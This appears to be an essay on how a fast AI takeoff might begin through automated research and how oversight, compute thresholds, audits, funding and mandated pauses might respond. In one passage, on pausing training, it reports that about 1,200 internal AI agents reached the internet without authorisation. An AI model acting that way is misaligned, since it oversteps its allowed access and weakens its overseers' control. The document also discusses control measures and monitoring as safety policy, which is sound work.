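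Anthropic has published test scores that began rising faster, and METR could rule out faster growth in computation as the cause. OpenAI has published results showing that its loss fell much faster, but nobody outside the company knows why, and its models' general abilities do not appear to have broken their trend.

### Weak researchers, strong mathematicians

To take over the labs' research, AI will need to do more than carry out instructions well. Epoch AI tried recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in November 2026 that, when doing research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Anthropic likewise says Claude still lags well behind people at judging which problems are worth working on.

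Yet in the same year AI solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. People still disagree about where the main idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

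That would have been about a hundred years of continuous work for a single agent. Effort on this scale can make up for poor first attempts if something reliably rejects wrong answers, as proof checkers do in mathematics. AI research has good tests for some things, such as whether a training program runs faster, which may be why Claude does so well at speeding them up. But it has no cheap test of whether an idea that works in a small model will still work in one that costs a thousand times more to train. AI could therefore speed up much of the labs' work while people and the supply of chips continue to limit the rest.

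### Forecasts after the METR report

The new measurements surprised several forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also puts METR's result several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Cotra calls the METR report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

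Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August reaches 100 per cent in about November 2027. An exponential curve through the same two points would have reached it in October 2026, when METR still found that AI could not do the most important work alone.

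The METR report made Davidson much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He changed his mind only moderately about whether progress would then keep accelerating without more chips, which depends on r, the return to research effort. A moderate rise in AI's abilities has produced a large rise in useful research labour, so the first part of the feedback loop looks much stronger than he had thought. But computing power could still become a bottleneck, and some improvements may appear only when labs train larger models.

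Davidson says the outcome "still could go either way" and is less convinced of an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, seems to be. He adds that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he does not think the world could handle that either.

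## Where attention should go under each view

If the world could not cope with AI progress at two or three times its present pace, preparation has to start before everyone agrees on how a fast takeoff would begin. But the four views imply different preparations.

| View | Whom to oversee | What to monitor | What safety research to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will produce a sudden jump (Hanson) | Nobody in particular, since ordinary law is enough for now | Signs that AI is about to replace most human labour | Little now, more later out of savings |
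| Outsiders will find a new kind of AI (Byrnes) | Too many small groups to choose from | Learning methods that still look useless | Control of brain-like AI before it exists |
| A leading lab could make the breakthrough | The labs' exploratory teams and rich start-ups | Unreleased models and sudden internal gains | Safeguards that would work on an unfamiliar model |
| Gradual research could speed itself up | The labs with the most chips | How much research AI does and how fast models improve | Ways to check AI's research and to slow it down |

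### Saving money and knowing when to spend it

Hanson's plan to save now and pay for research later makes sense if human-level AI is a century away, because a fund that earns 5 per cent a year doubles about every 14 years and could become very large by then. If human-level AI is three years away, the fund grows by only 16 per cent, and researchers lose three years of work.

The plan therefore depends on recognising when the dangerous systems are in sight. They may be in sight already, since Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have models they are struggling to make safe enough to release. Hanson could answer that these models may not resemble the ones that eventually cause trouble. But without an agreed trigger for spending, the fund's trustees could keep saving until it was too late. They could choose a trigger in advance, such as AI doing half of the research at any leading lab with only high-level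 supervision.

Some problems may also be impossible to postpone. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could squeeze a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing people to make decisions that are hard to reverse. These decisions concern new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and the rights of digital minds, as well as the control of AI. Someone who shares Hanson's confidence that companies will keep control of their systems would still have reason to prepare for the other problems.

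### Preparing for a method nobody has found

Byrnes wants researchers to work out how to control brain-like AI while it still seems irrelevant, because there may be almost no time once it looks relevant. In *Foom & Doom 1* he asks for work on giving such an AI safe goals and on procedures for testing it in isolation. He wants this even if superintelligence is 25 years away, since people routinely plan that far ahead for climate change and infrastructure. Researchers can already study the brain.

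A funder would have to choose projects carefully. Research on what gives people their motives might help make a brain-like AI safe, but research on how people learn might help somebody build one, and the same project could easily do both. Byrnes hopes that attempts to discover how the cortex learns will keep failing until somebody has a much better safety plan.

Many people at the labs hope that AI will do much of the safety research. Byrnes thinks this would fail for brain-like AI, because any version good enough to help would find it much easier to invent superintelligence. He also expects tests to be less informative, since an AI that keeps learning might fail a test and work out the answer later.

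Byrnes's view offers much less guidance on what to monitor. A few specialists could look for programs that learn unfamiliar tasks from very little experience and without imitating people, which would take little effort. But if they found one, a public warning would draw attention to the method, and Byrnes thinks that would make the takeoff even more sudden. Slowing the takeoff would probably require one group to be far ahead, keep its algorithms secret and use up its lead on safety tests. He thinks this could gain months at best, and he doesn't expect anyone to do it.

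### Looking for surprises inside the labs

If a leading lab makes the breakthrough, inspectors will know where to look, but they may not hear about it in time. Papers and public tests will be of limited help, because the labs have stopped publishing many of their methods and may keep their best models private. Inspectors would need access to unreleased models and to the small teams that try unusual ideas. They would also need access to start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence, which have enough money to develop a new method but may have no product to test.

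A rule could require labs to report any single change that saves an unusual amount of computation. At Greenblatt's rate of about 20-fold growth in effective compute per year, six months of progress is about a 4.5-fold increase (the square root of 20). A threshold at that level would exempt most refinements. But it might have missed the transformer at first, so labs would also have to report whether the saving grows with scale.

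California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, already does some of what this view requires. It protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it is less suited to a breakthrough that a lab keeps to itself.

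More openness can increase risk, since a leak could spread a dangerous method before anyone knew how to control it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) includes security against the theft of AI software among its minimum precautions. Inspectors would therefore need to learn about a breakthrough without making the details public.

The best research to fund under this view would not depend on how today's models work. For example, isolating an AI from the internet could help whatever learning method it used, but checking a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions works only if the model reasons in writing.

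### Measuring the pace of automated research

In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson suggested how labs could tell that AI was starting to speed up its own development. They could measure whether software was improving faster, test whether AI could complete hard research tasks alone, and find out how much more employees produced with AI's help. He wanted outside oversight and strong information security in place by the time these signs appeared. People disagree about how much of the acceleration AI has caused, but all of the signs have now appeared at Anthropic in some form, so by Davidson's standard the oversight and security should already be in place.

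Chan and colleagues recommended more detailed measures in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that their paper came from a University of Cambridge programme and that the group, which includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a personal capacity. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that they consider an intelligence explosion far from certain, but they think there would be little time to adjust once one began.

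They want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies. Companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. The last item could reveal a change that would not show up in the share of work automated. An AI that did 90 per cent of the routine programming might matter less than one that decided which large training run to start.

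METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a useful trial of this idea, but the company removed most of the key evidence before publication. If auditors could give a government the full evidence, the government would depend less on what a company chose to publish.

Chan and colleagues also suggest a speed limit on the growth of AI's capabilities, isolated networks for AI research, and the power to shut down dangerous experiments. A speed limit would need an agreed way to measure how fast capabilities are growing. In 2026 OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times as fast as before, while two broad indexes of ability showed no such change. A limit based on loss might have forced OpenAI to slow down, while one based on the indexes might have had no effect.

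Human approval is also hard to define. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* discusses a 2024 proposal by international scientists that no AI should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help, but points out that nobody has made clear what meaningful approval would involve. A manager who approves a month of AI research after reading a one-page summary has approved it only formally.

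### The 2026 proposals for slowing down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. One version had 1,171 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a slightly higher total. The letter argued that companies and countries might need the option to slow down, but that competition makes it hard for any of them to do so alone. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

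Pausing training is hard for a lab, but possible. Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after about 1,200 of its internal agents reached the internet without authorisation. But that pause followed an embarrassing incident, and a company would find it harder to stop because of a danger that had not yet materialised.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and went further in September, calling on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). In November he proposed a law with five parts: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. But he opposes a complete pause (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei,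 2026). He considers one infeasible, does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and thinks companies can build it safely.

The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the 14 days could become longer.

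Such a wait would lengthen what Ord calls the generation time. In the earlier example, each generation of AI took a month to build and doubled efficiency. The table shows how much a wait after each generation would change the result.

| Wait after each new model | Generations in a year | Growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 4,096-fold |
| 14 days | 8 | 256-fold |
| 60 days | 4 | 16-fold |
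| 90 days | 3 | 8-fold |

The real effect would probably be smaller, because the previous model could keep doing research during the wait and a lab could pack more improvements into each generation. A 60-day wait would still slow a loop this fast considerably, while a 14-day wait would leave it extremely fast.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the voluntary wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop rather than slow down a little. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude would need six more generations to reach the critical level once recursive self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

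Other critics suspect the rules would mainly benefit the companies that propose them. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

The charge is most plausible for audits and risk assessments, which a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford but which might discourage a new competitor. It is less plausible for a waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier, because that would slow whoever was ahead and give the others time to catch up. But if all the leading labs had to wait, the rule could also protect them from one another. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of capture by exempting small developers whose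 models are far from the frontier and by having people outside the industry design the tests. The danger could be real whatever Anthropic's motives are, and several of the academics who signed the September paper have no AI company to protect.

US legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may still resist.

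### What rules based on computing power can see

Several laws use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which models need special attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations.

These lines are far above what Byrnes thinks a superintelligence might need. A graphics card that performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform about 10²⁰ in two weeks:

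10¹⁴ operations a second × 1.2 million seconds ≈ 10²⁰ operations

That is about 100,000 times below the European threshold and a million times below the American ones. One such card would need more than six years to perform the 2 × 10²² operations that Byrnes estimates, but a regulator would find it almost as hard to notice the ten H100s he expects researchers to use.

| Training run | Operations | Against the EU's 10²⁵ | Against the American 10²⁶ |
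|---|---|---|---|
| One graphics card for two weeks | 10²⁰ | 100,000 times below | 1,000,000 times below |
| Ten H100s for two weeks | 10²² | 1,000 times below | 10,000 times below |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 times above | 5 times below |
| GPT-5, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 times above | 1.5 times below |
| A first version of brain-like AI, if it is as inefficient as Greenblatt suggests | 3 × 10²⁶ | 30 times above | 3 times above |

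Lowering the threshold to 10²² would not solve the problem. A training run that size cost about $7,000 at 2025 prices, and mid-sized versions of GPT-3 from 2020 would have exceeded the limit. Regulators would have to watch a huge number of harmless projects to find one dangerous one. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but it would have to know the model existed.

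Byrnes thinks it is practically impossible to regulate researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results. He mentions that the US once tried to restrict exports of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and the courts found the restrictions unconstitutional.

He also worries that campaigns against LLMs could make matters worse. Researchers who want to replace LLMs can present themselves as allies of the campaigners. Many already describe their work as making AI more controllable, robust or interpretable. Byrnes thinks they are mostly sincere, but he expects them to convince regulators that the research he considers most dangerous is a safer alternative. Campaigners could reduce this risk by objecting to uncontrolled superintelligence of any kind, though Byrnes concedes that the public paid little attention to such warnings before LLMs made the danger seem concrete.

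If Greenblatt is right that the early versions of a new method will need large clusters of chips, rules for large data centres would still apply when they mattered most. They would also apply to a lab that adopted an outsider's idea and scaled it up. They would fail only if the method could run on few chips almost from the start.

Thresholds have weaknesses even for the leading labs. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could take 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁴ in two. The labs' newest models would probably still cross the threshold, but smaller developers could reach today's abilities without crossing it. SB 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that raised billions of dollars and only did research could be exempt from those duties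 even if it trained a model with far more than 10²⁶ operations.

Thresholds also apply to training, whereas automated research happens when a lab runs its models. A lab could go from running a thousand AI researchers to running a million without starting another large training run. Computing power is still a reasonable guide to which companies need auditors, but the auditors would need another way to find out how fast research was going.

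### Dividing effort between labs and outsiders

A funder who finds more than one view plausible does not have to put all their money into work based on the most likely one. Where the money should go depends on how likely each scenario is and how much extra work could improve the outcome. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a fast takeoff is coming, with an 80 per cent chance that it starts in a leading lab and a 20 per cent chance that it starts with outsiders. A funder can pay for five safety research teams. If the takeoff starts in a lab, the first team to prepare for that would reduce the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points, and each further team would achieve less because the best projects go first. Hardly anyone is preparing for a takeoff that starts with outsiders, so the first team to do so would reduce the chance of disaster in that scenario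 by 5 points, but useful projects would soon run out. Multiplying each reduction by the probability of its scenario gives the value of each team:

| Team | Preparing for a lab takeoff | Preparing for an outsider takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.60 | 0.2 × 5.0 = 1.00 |
| Second | 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 | 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.50 |
| Third | 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 | 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 |
| Fourth | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
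| Fifth | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

The best plan is to have four teams prepare for a lab takeoff and one for an outsider takeoff. This reduces the chance of disaster by 5.48 percentage points, compared with 4.80 if all five prepare for a lab takeoff. Although an outsider takeoff is less likely, the fifth team does about three times as much good preparing for it as it would preparing for a lab takeoff. Assigning the team there would be worthwhile as long as the chance of an outsider takeoff was above about 7 per cent.

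The split depends on how much a team can achieve by preparing for each kind of takeoff. Suppose companies and governments already pay for so much research on the labs' models that each new team preparing for a lab takeoff achieves only a quarter as much. Two of the five teams should then prepare for an outsider takeoff, even though it is no more likely than before. If instead each team preparing for an outsider takeoff achieves only a fifth as much, because the learning method behind it does not exist yet, all five should prepare for a lab takeoff.

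The answer can also differ between oversight and research. Inspectors can visit a few leading labs but not every small group with ten chips, so nearly all spending on oversight should go to the labs, even if outsiders are fairly likely to start a takeoff. Research on controlling brain-like AI can be done without knowing who will build it, so its share of the research budget could be much larger than outsiders' share of the oversight budget. Hanson would also consider saving the money, and would fund a team only if it did more good now than the same money could do later.

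When choosing among the lab projects, a funder should also consider what companies will do anyway. Companies have strong commercial reasons to fix faults that customers notice, but much weaker reasons to look for faults that training has merely hidden, so outside money would probably achieve more on the hidden faults.

Some preparations are useful under several views. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes a strategy from the research organisation RAND that advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because nobody knows how AI will develop. The strategy includes emergency plans and ways to verify international agreements. Verification would help mainly if a takeoff needed large data centres, but a government could use an emergency plan wherever the takeoff began.
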